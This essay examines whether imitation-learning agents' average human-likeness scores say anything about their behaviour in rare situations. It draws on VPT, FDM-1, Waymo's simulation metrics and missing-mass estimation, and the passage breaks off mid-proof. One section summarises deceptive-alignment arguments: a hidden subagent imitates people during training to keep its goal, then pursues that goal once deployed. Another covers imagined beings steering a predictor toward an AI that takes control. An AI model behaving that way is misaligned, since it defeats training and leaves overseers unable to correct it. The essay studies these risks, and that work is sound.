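# Does human-like behavior on average show that an AI agent will stay within bounds in rare situations?

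## Imitation agents and the argument that copying people is safe

Imitation learning is a way to build an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Engineers record people driving a car, playing a game or using a computer, and train the program to do the same. In the main alternative, reinforcement learning, engineers reward the program for results, whatever behavior produces them.

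An imitation agent is a program trained mainly to predict and reproduce what people do. The people whose recorded behavior it copies are called its demonstrators. Some researchers think imitation agents are safer than agents built in other ways because people hardly ever do catastrophic things, so a good copy of people should hardly ever do them either.

It is hard to tell whether a copy is good enough to be safe. Developers judge a copy by a human-likeness score, which is any measure of how closely an agent's behavior matches human behavior, averaged over a test set. A typical test set consists almost entirely of ordinary situations, but safety depends on the agent's tail behavior, meaning what it does in the few situations that are rare, new or deliberately provoked. A high average score might be strong evidence about tail behavior or almost no evidence at all.

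### Behavioral cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, in which a program learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI paper about an agent for the building game Minecraft, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) write the policy as π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ), the probability of an action at time t given every observation up to t. The policy cannot use later frames, because an agent in the middle of a game hasn't seen them yet.

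For each recorded moment, the penalty is −log π(a), where a is the action the demonstrator took and π(a) is the probability the policy gave it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the policy to lower the total penalty, or loss, over the data set. The total is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators' frequencies. If 70 percent of players turn left at a certain fork, the best clone turns left there with probability 0.7. So behavioral cloning trains a policy to do everything people do, including foolish and malicious acts, as often as people do it.

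The method is decades old. In 1988, Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network for steering a land vehicle. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about an agent for the shooting game Quake, cites ALVINN as an early example.

### Learning from video

Behavioral cloning needs recorded actions, which most recordings of people do not contain. A video of somebody playing a game, for example, usually shows the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Some developers record the inputs directly. Others find videos that show an image of the player's controller on screen, and use software to detect which buttons are pressed. *Cortex* describes NitroGen's data set, which contains 40,000 hours of such video. Ordinary video is far more plentiful, but developers have to infer the actions in it.

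The usual tool is an inverse dynamics model. The one that *Watch and Learn* (2025) applies to desktop computers takes two consecutive screens and predicts the action that turned the first into the second. This is easier than cloning because the model's input includes the result of the action. In a game, for example, if a block has disappeared in the second frame, the player was hitting it.

Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. On held-out contractor recordings, the model got 90.6 percent of keypresses right and accounted for 97 percent of the variance in mouse movement. The researchers then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web and kept the roughly 70,000 hours of clean footage from the game's survival mode. They used the inverse dynamics model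 to label all of this footage, then trained a policy on those labels by behavioral cloning.

The resulting agent worked the mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, or 72,000 an hour. It felled trees, cut planks, swam, hunted animals, killed zombies at night and took rare items from village chests, as human players do, but it did some things much less often. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Part of that gap may reflect skill, since the contractors were proficient players and the agent was copying whoever posts videos. But the researchers also found that changes in prediction accuracy did not reliably match changes in play. The loss on web video kept falling throughout training, though the agent's play stopped improving about a third of the way in. On the contractors' recordings, the loss began to rise after seven passes through the data, but play did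 not get worse. If an average prediction score is a poor guide to how often an agent makes a crafting table, one of the most ordinary acts in Minecraft, there is little reason to trust it about acts that hardly ever occur.

Other developers train mostly without action labels. Their model learns its own codes, called latent actions, for whatever changed between two frames, and training favors codes that help predict the next frame, as *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains. In LAPA, a robot-control system described in the survey *From Video to Control* (2026), the policy first learns to predict the latent code from a picture and an instruction, and in use it outputs real robot movements. According to *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), the training is still mostly behavioral cloning, with a small labeled set to translate codes into physical controls. The codes may not distinguish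 acts that look alike on screen but differ in meaning, such as digging through rock and digging through somebody's wall.

The same methods are now used for office work. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turned 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million steps of computer use, and training on them raised an agent's success rate on a standard set of desktop tasks from 9.3 to 15.8 percent. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a newer and much larger case, FDM-1. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labeled, then collected 11 million hours of video for that model to label. FDM-1 was trained on a portion of this video to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the video and actions so far. It was not built on a language model. The figures for FDM-1 are the company's own. The company also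 reports that the agent learned mouse control better from the inferred labels than from the contractors' recordings, but learned typing more slowly, probably because the inferred labels were noisy.

The training data for FDM-1 contained no network delay. Because the model "has never seen lag before", the company put its processors in the same region as the virtual computers that the agent was operating, which cut the delay between screen and action to 11 milliseconds. This was sensible engineering, but it also suggests that the developers were reluctant to rely on the agent's behavior under a condition absent from its data, even one as mild as a slow connection.

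### A shared building game

The builder is an imaginary agent that a company has trained on video of people playing a building game in a shared world. Players dig stone, cut wood and build houses. The rare act in this example is destroying something another player has built. The builder's numbers are also invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose that once in every ten hours of play, a person spends 36 seconds (0.1% of the time) alone, holding a tool, beside a building another player made. If one such visit in 1,000 ends with the person wrecking the building, that happens once in 10,000 hours. In the 70,000 hours of video used to train VPT, a developer could then expect about 7,000 visits and seven wrecked buildings. Some newer Minecraft agents learn from much less. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) lists 2,500 hours of recorded play for one agent and 3,000 for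 the video model behind another. Three thousand hours would contain about 300 visits and probably no wrecked buildings.

Destroying a house takes no special skill, because the player holds down the same button that mines stone. A real agent has already done something similar. When Baker and colleagues gave the VPT agent further training on recordings of contractors building houses, it got much better at crafting, but it also raided villages more often. No player owns the villages, so the raids hurt nobody, and human players raid them too. Still, an agent that copies people can also copy their looting, and the researchers list "emulating inappropriate behavior" among the harms that developers will have to assess as the method spreads to other fields.

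### The argument from indistinguishability

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced program trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, they conclude that it will probably not do this.

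Cohen and Hutter also argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts disaster from imitation learners. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from humans, which they consider a safe target, so a critic has to show carefully how training would miss it. Whether they are right matters because they want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and to leave imitation learners largely alone.

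The argument applies to any act X that would be bad for an agent to commit, not just to causing extinction.

1. (Rarity) People almost never do X.
2. (Closeness) The agent is close to people in every situation it will meet.
3. (Transfer) The closeness is of a kind that keeps improbable acts improbable.

If all three hold, the agent almost never does X. For the builder, X is destroying another player's work.

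Measuring an agent can't show that such behavior is rare among people. In the building game, a researcher could check this by watching people play. In the case of extinction, nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has had much opportunity to, so history doesn't show what people do with that kind of power. The remark that few people would accept extinction fills part of the gap, but it is a judgment about what people want and isn't based on what they have done.

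Transfer is a mathematical claim, and whether it is true depends on what "close" means. Suppose the builder differs from people in one action out of 1,000, which most measures would count as very close. If people do X in one action out of a million, the builder could still do X about 1,000 times as often as they do. Other definitions of closeness allow a smaller difference in how often the builder and people do X.

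A human-likeness score is therefore evidence only about Closeness, and it does not establish even that, because Closeness covers every situation and the score is an average. The builder could match people exactly in 999 moments out of 1,000 and, in the remaining one, alone beside a neighbor's house, dig into the wall as if it were rock. It would agree with people 99.9 percent of the time but wreck a house on every visit, while people wreck one on one visit in 1,000. Training would probably prevent an error this large, since 7,000 recorded visits are plenty to learn from, but an evaluator who had only the score could not tell whether it had. The video may contain no example of a still rarer situation, such as a neighbor having just bricked the builder into a cellar. Training would then not directly correct what the builder does in that situation, nor would a test set taken from the same kind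 of video check it.

Developers may not want to keep an agent close to human behavior. Standard Intelligence expects "superhuman performance on general computer tasks" from the series of models that began with FDM-1. After cloning, Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward their agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent learned to collect diamonds in almost 20 percent of ten-minute games, compared with 15 percent for people with the same goal. During this phase, a penalty discouraged the agent from departing from the cloned policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this common safeguard is weak. An agent trained to outperform its demonstrators is no longer the pure imitator that the safety argument assumes. It may also combine human-like drives with superhuman capabilities, and *Safety from Honesty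 in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organization LawZero, warns that such AIs could be dangerous.

### Departures on chosen occasions

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments that an imitator could turn on people. Two matter most here, because each describes an imitator that nearly always behaves like a person but departs from human behavior on a few occasions determined by something inside it. These departures would barely change an average score.

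Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put forward the stranger of the two arguments in 2016. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, a powerful predictor weighs many explanations of its data. One possible explanation is that intelligent beings somewhere else are broadcasting the data, in case a predictor is simulating them to predict it. These beings could reproduce human behavior until a moment they choose, then insert a "mistake" that serves their own ends, for instance by leading to an AI that takes control of humanity. This explanation fits every past observation as well as the true one does. If the predictor gives it enough weight, the predictor will reproduce the mistakes too. Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the systems that developers will end up building.

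The reply is that an explanation without the imagined beings is simpler. The beings have to pick our world out of some range of worlds that are important and open to exploitation. A predictor could use that same range directly, without the beings, and this shorter explanation would account for the data equally well. Including the beings doesn't save complexity elsewhere either, because a full explanation has to specify where in the world the data come from whether or not anybody is broadcasting. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings did make the explanation simpler, people ought to believe the same explanation of everything they have ever seen.

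The better-known argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on what they call deceptive alignment. Training might produce a network that contains a subagent, a part with its own goal. The subagent would understand that it is in training and that training alters any network whose outputs differ from what people did. To keep its goal from being altered, it would let the network imitate people well, then pursue the goal after developers deployed the network. During training, this network would produce the same outputs as a network that only imitated people.

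Cohen and Hutter first object that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learning, and that people have applied the conclusion to imitation without argument. They then question how the subagent would acquire its beliefs. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world. These beliefs would not help it predict what a person does next. A subagent whose model of the world ended with the current computation would predict equally well and be simpler.

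Their remaining argument is that training should remove the subagent because it does so little useful work. Another part of the network must work out how a human would act, and throughout training the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer. Training could replace the subagent with a constant yes or put its parameters to better use, and the subagent could not stop this, because approving is the only choice that keeps the outputs human-like. They call this "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on how the network is built. In networks that reuse the same parameters for several jobs, the imitating part and the scheming part might overlap, and that case needs more careful analysis.

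David Krueger argued in 2019 that imitation could go wrong even without a schemer. Doing a thing in the best possible way can be a simpler concept than doing it as a human would, so an imitator might learn and act on the simpler concept in some contexts. For example, an agent imitating a builder might take dressed stone from the house next door because that is the best way to get it quickly. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to model the whole data set, and that a model that predicts human behavior in most contexts but optimal behavior in a few special ones is cumbersome. They add that an advanced learner should be able to tell a human plan from an optimal one.

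These replies make a hidden schemer look unlikely, and they seem hard to answer when applied to Christiano's version. But they are arguments about what training would favor, and the paper contains no experiment. Behavioral testing does not help much, because the subagent in the 2019 argument imitates well in every situation that resembles training, so both sides predict a perfect human-likeness score. The case against the schemer is based on simplicity, so it supports only the conclusion that a schemer is unlikely, without an estimate of the probability.

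### Errors that nobody planned

The debate over hidden agents leaves out ordinary mistakes. That is reasonable for Cohen and Hutter's purpose, because taking control of humanity would need a long series of well-chosen actions, which mistakes would not produce. Baker and colleagues illustrate how unlikely even a simple series is by chance. With the normal game controls, getting a single log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, which a policy acting at random would manage about once in 2⁶⁰ (a billion billion) tries.

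The builder has learned to attack blocks fluently, not at random, because its demonstrators do so all the time. It can wreck a house without a long plan, by misjudging just once which blocks to attack.

Here a preference for simplicity can even favor the wrong rule. It counts against a hidden schemer because the data can be explained without one. But "dig whatever is in front of you" is simpler than "dig whatever is in front of you unless another player put it there", so a learner that prefers simpler rules will lean toward the first when the video seldom distinguishes the two. Cohen and Hutter would answer that an advanced algorithm will likely find a better explanation when one is close by. That is plausible for exceptions that demonstrators had occasion to show, but it doesn't help with exceptions that never came up on video.

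Inferred labels also introduce errors. VPT's inverse dynamics model got nearly one keypress in ten wrong on recordings of ordinary play, and because that figure is an average, errors could be more common in unusual moments. An agent's mistakes also lead to further mistakes, which researchers call compounding error. *Cortex* traces the idea to work on DAgger, a training method that collects new demonstrations as the agent learns. A small slip puts the agent in a situation its demonstrators rarely faced, where its next choice is less reliable and can lead it somewhere even less familiar. For example, the builder might miss a jump, fall into a neighbor's courtyard and have to get out. One proposed remedy, which *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* builds on, is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A builder that can't ask will do what it has seen people do when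 stone or wood is in the way, and the same sixty attack actions that take a log from a tree will also take one out of the neighbor's wall.

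## What human-likeness scores measure, and which situations dominate them

A builder that takes logs out of its neighbor's wall could still get an excellent human-likeness score, depending on what the score averages and how much each part counts. Some scores compare an agent's actions or paths with recorded human ones. Others compare overall statistics or use judges' verdicts on short clips.

### Agreement with recorded actions

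The simplest human-likeness score is how often an agent, given a situation from a recording of a person, chooses the same action the person took. Each recorded step normally has the same weight, so a situation counts in proportion to the time people spend in it. In a building game, for example, most of the score comes from walking and digging.

Suppose the builder agrees with people at 95 percent of steps, and one step in 100,000 comes from the rare situation where a neighbor has bricked it into a cellar. A test set of a million steps would then include about ten from the cellar. If the builder's agreement there fell from 95 percent to zero, its total disagreements would rise from 50,000 to about 50,010, and its overall score would fall by 0.95 × 1/100,000, or about 0.001 percentage points.

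Many of the 50,000 disagreements aren't mistakes. At the fork where 70 percent of players turn left, a perfect copy agrees with a randomly chosen player 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an agent that always turns left agrees 70 percent of the time. An agent can therefore raise its agreement score by never taking the less common action. That might be welcome when the less common action is destroying a house, but it makes the agent less like people.

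The −log π(a) penalty used in training doesn't have this flaw, because it rewards matching people's frequencies, but averaging still dilutes it. If the policy gave a probability of one in a billion to what a person in the cellar did, that step would have a very large penalty of 20.7. If such steps made up one in 100,000, they would add only 0.0002 to the average.

### Distance from the recorded path

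Driving researchers often compare a simulated car's path with the real car's path. Average displacement error is the distance in meters between the two cars' positions at the same moment, averaged over all steps and all the cars in the test. Every step and every meter has the same weight, so a car that is one meter too far to the left adds the same amount to the error whether the next lane is empty or has a truck in it.

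Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out another limitation. A driver can usually do several realistic things next, but the recording contains only one of them. If the real driver went straight and the simulated one turns right, the two are soon far apart, even if many people turn right there.

The usual remedy is to simulate the scene several times and keep only the path closest to the recording. This deals with the right turn, but it throws away the runs that matter most for safety. With 32 simulations, an agent could score very well if one path followed the real driver, even if the other 31 left the road.

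### Differences in overall statistics

A researcher can also ignore individual paths and compare distributions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, do this for speed, rate of turning, and distance to the nearest other road user. For each quantity they sort the values from all the recorded scenes into one histogram, p, and the values from all the simulated scenes into another, q. They then compute the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two:

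√( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where m = ½(p + q)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the histograms are identical. Each bin counts in proportion to how often the speeds of people or simulated drivers fall into it, so common speeds dominate the score.

For speed, a simulator called CAT-K had a distance of 0.0102 from the recordings. If its cars also drove at a speed no person ever reaches at one moment in 100,000, the distance would rise to about 0.0104. That is still below the 0.0105 of the next-best existing simulator in the comparison, so a reader of the results would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

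Pooling also discards the circumstances in which each event happened. Simulated cars could brake as often and as hard as real ones but at the wrong moments, and the speed histograms would still match. The builder could break as many blocks an hour as people do, regardless of who owned them. Montali and colleagues found comparisons over a whole data set rather insensitive, which is one reason their score compares each simulated scene with its recording.

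### Judges who watch short clips

Judges come closest to testing the indistinguishability that Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on. They watch clips of people and of the agent without knowing which is which, and the score is usually the share of the agent's clips that they take for human. A trained classifier can do the same job. If it is right only half the time on an equal mix of human and agent clips, it has detected no usable difference between them. People have the advantage of not needing to be told what to look for, so they may notice a pointless jump or an odd pause that no statistic covers.

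Each clip normally has the same weight, so the score depends on which clips the judges see. Two hundred clips of 20 seconds each come to 67 minutes of play. If a situation arises once in 100 hours, the chance that at least one of those clips includes it is about 1 percent. A researcher would need about 12,500 clips for a 50 percent chance of including it. If one of the 200 clips did show the situation, that clip could change the score by only half a percentage point.

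The judge might not recognize the problem anyway. A twenty-second clip of the builder taking down a wall looks like ordinary renovation unless it also shows who built the wall.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The most carefully designed of these scores comes from Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. Since 2023 it has run a public competition for simulated road users. Developers need simulated road users like these to test driving software in simulated traffic, because cars replayed from a recording can't react when the software does something new.

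For each scene, an entrant receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second. Each simulation has to move every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start, up to 128 in total. The scoring software then calculates how probable the real future would have been if the 32 simulations were a fair sample of the possibilities.

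A complete future is too complicated for this, so the software scores separate features of it. For a car's speed, it builds a histogram from the speeds in the 32 simulations and reads off the probability, pₜ, of the bin that contains the recorded speed at step t. It then averages the logarithms over the T steps and converts back:

m = exp( (1/T) Σ log pₜ )

The result is a number between 0 and 1. In the original design, the eight seconds share one histogram, so a simulated car doesn't have to brake at exactly the same tenth of a second as the real one. This also means that even a perfect copy of the recording scores below 1. Montali and colleagues report an overall score of 0.722 for such a copy, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean "70 percent human".

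The original version had nine components. In 2025 Waymo added a tenth, for running red lights, and Waymo's *Sim Agents* page now defines all ten. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights in the 2025 version:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether a road user collides with another | 0.25 |
| Whether it leaves the drivable area | 0.25 |
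| Distance to the nearest other road user | 0.10 |
| Time until a vehicle would hit another at constant speed | 0.10 |
| Speed | 0.05 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 |
| Distance to the edge of the road | 0.05 |
| Whether a vehicle runs a red light | 0.05 |

Collisions and road departures make up half of the total score. In 2023 they made up 36 percent, with each weighted twice as heavily as each other component.

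Montali and colleagues reject the simpler option of scoring agents on collision rate alone, because an agent that never moves has no collisions. They also observe that real traffic contains close calls, crashes and distracted drivers. Some entrants had taken steps to avoid or discard simulated futures with collisions, and the designers remark that this could remove the rare events at the tail of the distribution of human driving. The competition aims for realism, and a realistic population of simulated drivers should crash now and then, so an entrant can fall short by being too careful.

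Even with a weight of 0.25, the collision component also has little effect on the overall score when crashes are rare. Suppose that in one scene in 1,000, the simulated traffic crashes in all 32 runs while the real traffic drove safely. The collision component for that scene falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, which lowers the overall score by at most 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. For a single car, that rate means a crash every 2.2 hours. The two best published entries in Pei and colleagues' ranking were 0.0006 apart, so an agent could have this defect and still come first.

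The effect is smaller still if only one of the 32 runs ends in a crash. Montali and colleagues add 0.1 to the count in each bin so that no outcome has zero probability. The probability of "no collision" then falls from 0.997 with no crashes to 0.966 with one. An agent can also score high overall despite a poor collision record, as the top scorer in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) did.

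### How much driving the test contains

The test set has 44,920 eight-second scenes, or about 100 hours of driving, counting one vehicle per scene. The amount of distinct driving is smaller because Waymo cut overlapping scenes from longer recordings. Across the whole data set, 574 hours of recordings yielded 1,456 hours of scenes. If the overlap is similar in the test set, it holds about 45 hours of distinct driving. Counting every vehicle would give a larger total, but cars on the same stretch of road at the same moment mostly face the same situation.

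A maneuver that a driver makes once in ten hours should appear about ten times in 100 hours, which is enough for a rough comparison. A maneuver made once in 100 hours has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. Someone who drives an hour a day and crashes once in ten years crashes once every 3,650 hours, so 100 hours of such driving have a less than 3 percent chance of including a crash. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the data set has few examples of rare events in real driving, and suggest that researchers collect more close calls or create difficult starting conditions artificially.

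Errors in the recordings can also outnumber real events. Wang and colleagues ran their own collision check on recorded traffic, excluding stationary vehicles, and it flagged a collision in 5.2 percent of scenes. If those were real crashes, there would be one about every two and a half minutes. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) similarly reports collisions in 7.5 percent of recorded Waymo scenes and 13.6 percent of recorded scenes from another data set, nuPlan. Nearly all of these must be false alarms, for example where the outlines of two tracked vehicles overlap although the vehicles never touched. Waymo now models vehicles as capsules instead of boxes, which should remove some false alarms. When its check still flags a false collision, an agent's score drops for not reproducing it.

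There is far more data about the agent than about people. Running 32 simulations of each of the 44,920 scenes gives nearly 3,200 hours for each vehicle followed. If the agent crashed once in 1,000 hours, the simulations would probably contain about three crashes. These would not visibly change the score, but a developer could find them by searching the simulations. So part of the problem comes from averaging rather than from a lack of data. However, the simulations all start from ordinary recorded scenes, so they can't show what the agent does after an extraordinary start.

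### What the scores do well

Human-likeness scores are good for detecting agents that behave badly most of the time. In the 2023 results, an agent that moved at random scored 0.155 and one that kept every road user at its last speed and heading scored 0.287, while the best entry scored 0.645. The component scores also help locate a fault. The constant-speed agent never turned a corner, so it scored only 0.019 for turning speed, compared with 0.563 for a copy of the recording.

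Human-likeness scores also reveal subtler faults if they are common. An agent that produces the same future 32 times may look fine in any single clip, but it scores worse than one whose futures vary as people's do. Failing such a test is informative, and a developer would have little reason to test rarer situations until the agent passes.

Designers can also add a term to the score when they learn of a problem, as Waymo did with red lights. The new term can then affect training as well as evaluation. Pei and colleagues used Waymo's overall score as the reward in one stage of training, and their agent improved slightly on collisions, road departures and red lights.

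Another improvement is to change the denominator. In the same set of CAT-K simulations, Wang and colleagues found that 3.4 percent of moving road users collided, but 15.7 percent of scenes included a collision. For traffic lights they report only the share of scenes with a violation, because most road users at any moment aren't at a light, and including them would make violations look rarer than they are. A developer could go further and count only the occasions when a violation was possible. For the builder, that means dividing the number of wrecked buildings by the number of visits to other players' buildings. An agent that wrecked a building on one visit in ten would then stand out against people's one in 1,000, even if such visits took up very little playing time. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists collision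 rate per scene alongside Waymo's score, and reporting the two separately keeps good ordinary driving from hiding the crashes.

All of these changes depend on knowing which situation to look for and having examples of it. Giving collisions extra weight makes each one count for more, but it doesn't add rare scenes to the test. To give a scene that comes up once in 100,000 the influence of one that comes up once in 100, a developer would have to count it 1,000 times. The Waymo test set would probably not contain such a scene at all, and if it did, the score would depend heavily on what one driver did on one occasion.

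### Ruling out what people would not do

Another approach is to call an agent human-like if it does nothing that a person clearly would not do, however it behaves otherwise. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) doubles the weight on collisions and road departures for a similar reason, calling them "unambiguous indicators of unrealistic driving", but it still averages them with everything else.

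Wang and colleagues come closer to a purely negative definition. Their software labels a step of simulated driving as reasonable only if the road user does not collide, leave the road, drive the wrong way, jitter back and forth, stop for no reason, or disobey a traffic light (which includes standing still at a green one). They trained a model on these labels and used it to steer CAT-K away from unreasonable moves. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7 to 10.8 percent, but the overall Waymo score got worse, from 0.765 to 0.719.

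Wang and colleagues explain the lower score with an example. In one recording, a car slows down, probably for an obstruction that the recording vehicle couldn't see, and disappears from the record after about four seconds. CAT-K copies the slowing and stops its car in the middle of an empty road, while the steered version drives on. The stopped car scores 0.61 and the moving one 0.51. They chose this example, and they have an interest in criticizing a score that rates their method lower. But the result follows from how the score is calculated, since the score compares every simulation with a single recorded future and doesn't account for why the driver braked.

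A list of prohibited acts has advantages for safety. Each act is counted separately, so hours of normal driving can't hide it. The checks also work where there are no recordings of people, since detecting that a car has left the road doesn't require a human example. And a developer can limit how often a named act may occur, which is hard to do with general resemblance to human behavior.

The main weakness is that someone has to think of each act in advance. Wang and colleagues' list covers failures that their simulator produces often. Even the rarest, driving the wrong way, accounts for 2.5 percent of the bad steps in their training data, or about 57,000 steps. An act that no simulation has produced is unlikely to be on anyone's list.

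The right behavior can also depend on the situation. It is strange for a car to stop on an empty road, but it should stop if a child has run into the road. The published rule for the stopping check lists exceptions for a blocking vehicle ahead, a red light and a sharp turn, but not for pedestrians. Applied literally, it would count stopping for the child as abnormal.

A negative definition also fails to describe people accurately, since people do crash and run red lights. It describes people on their best behavior, which is probably what a developer wants, but this changes the argument for safety. Cohen and Hutter expect an imitator to be safe because it resembles people, whereas an agent that passes a list of checks is safe only in the ways the list covers. A rule against breaking other players' blocks would catch the builder digging through its neighbor's wall, but not bricking up the neighbor's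 door.

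## Four kinds of rare situation

Whether a human-likeness score would reveal that the builder bricks up its neighbor's door depends partly on how the builder came to be standing there. A situation can be rare in four ways:

1. (Infrequent) It appears in the recordings of people, but seldom. For example, the builder is alone beside a house that another player made.
2. (Unseen) It does not appear in the recordings at all. A neighbor has bricked the builder into a cellar.
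3. (Self-inflicted) The agent gets into it through its own earlier errors. The builder has missed a jump and fallen into a courtyard.
4. (Selected) An opponent, an optimizer or a change of use makes it come up. A player has found out what the builder does in cellars and keeps walling it into one.

The four kinds overlap: the cellar in the last example is both unseen and selected. But an average score on human data is much better evidence about some kinds than about others.

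### Infrequent situations

An average score limits an agent's error rate in a rare situation, though often not by much. If the agent makes mistakes in a fraction ε of all recorded moments, and the situation accounts for a fraction p of those moments, its error rate in that situation is at most ε/p, because the mistakes there can't outnumber the total.

Suppose the builder makes a clear mistake at one moment in 2,000. In a situation that takes up a tenth of play, the builder's error rate can be at most 0.5 percent. Visits to other players' buildings take up only 0.1 percent of play, so it could be wrong half the time there. If a situation takes up one moment in 2,000 or less, the score sets no limit on the builder's error rate in it.

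Scoring the visits separately avoids this problem, but only if the test set contains enough of them. If the developer sets aside 700 of the 70,000 hours for testing, those hours should include about 70 visits. Letting the builder play on from the start of each visit would quickly expose an agent that always digs into the wall. But an agent that wrecks a building on one visit in 100, ten times the human rate, would about half the time get through all 70 visits without wrecking anything.

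### Unseen situations and the Good-Turing estimate

Some situations are missing from the data because nobody recorded them, and others because the developers removed them. Baker and colleagues trained a filter on 8,800 images that contractors had sorted, then used it to remove footage of other game modes, footage from other platforms, and footage with logos or the player's face on screen. They thought an agent trained on all the footage would probably still play well, but they filtered it for simplicity and to reduce computation. As a result, their agent learned only from players who start with nothing and have to gather or make everything they use.

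Nobody can list every situation that is missing, but a developer can estimate how often missing ones will come up. The unseen mass is the probability that the next situation is of a type absent from the data. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate is very simple:

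unseen mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) explains the formula by removing one observation from the data and checking whether its type appears in the rest. The type will be missing only if it occurred exactly once in the full data set. Repeating this check for every observation and averaging the results gives the formula. Because each check uses one observation fewer than the full data set, the estimate is slightly too high on average, but by at most one divided by the number of observations.

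Suppose a developer has a million observations, and 20,000 types occur exactly once. The estimate is then that about 2 percent of new situations (20,000/1,000,000) will be of an unseen type. If the builder enters a new situation every ten seconds, it will encounter an unseen type about every eight minutes.

With a million independent observations, this figure is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the estimate at between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n observations, so the typical error here is at most 0.08 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters if the estimate is 2 percent, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants to show that unseen situations come up less than once in 10,000 times. Estimates of such small probabilities need a small relative error, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018)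 reports that the relative error may not shrink to zero even with unlimited data, unless the probabilities of rare types fall off in a regular way. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no other estimator avoids this problem for every distribution.

Video also breaks the assumption that observations are independent. At 20 frames a second, one 36-second visit to a neighbor's house produces 720 frames. A developer who counts frames will find that almost no type occurs exactly once, and will therefore estimate that the total probability of unseen types is near zero. Counting each visit once would be better, as would checking how many situations in one person's videos appear in nobody else's.

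The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts situations into types. These figures are invented, but they show how large the effect can be:

| How the developer sorts a million situations | Types seen once | Estimated unseen mass |
|---|---|---|
| Day or night, above or below ground | 0 | 0% |
| Also by nearby materials and the tool in hand | 20,000 | 2% |
| Also by who built each nearby structure | 150,000 | 15% |
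| By the exact picture on screen | nearly 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |

Splitting types more finely can raise the estimate but never lower it. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* replaces types with a distance, so a situation counts as new if nothing in the data lies within a given radius of it. The developer has to choose the radius, and a smaller radius gives a larger estimate.

The best sorting would separate two situations whenever the right action differs between them. For the builder, a neighbor's wall and a cliff should be different types even if both are gray stone. But a developer who knew all these distinctions would already know most of what could go wrong. So "2 percent unseen" means little unless the developer explains how they sorted the situations.

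A test set of recordings held back at random will also contain unseen types, at about the estimated rate. The average score therefore includes some evidence about unseen situations, which carry a weight of 2 percent in this example, and a developer could score them separately as a group. Good results on that group would be a good sign that the agent can handle unfamiliar situations of the sort people often get into. They would be much weaker evidence about the cellar, which may not be in the test set either.

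### Self-inflicted situations and compounding error

A score computed on human recordings covers only the situations people got into, but an agent acting on its own can get into others. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much this can worsen the agent's performance.

Suppose the agent acts for T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, which is higher the worse things are going. Let ε be the share of steps at which the agent chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in situations the demonstrator gets into. To keep the argument simple, assume the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.

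1. Let ε₁, ε₂, … ε_T be the error rates at each step. Their average is ε, so they add up to Tε.
2. Until its first error, the agent has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a situation that the demonstrator gets into. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
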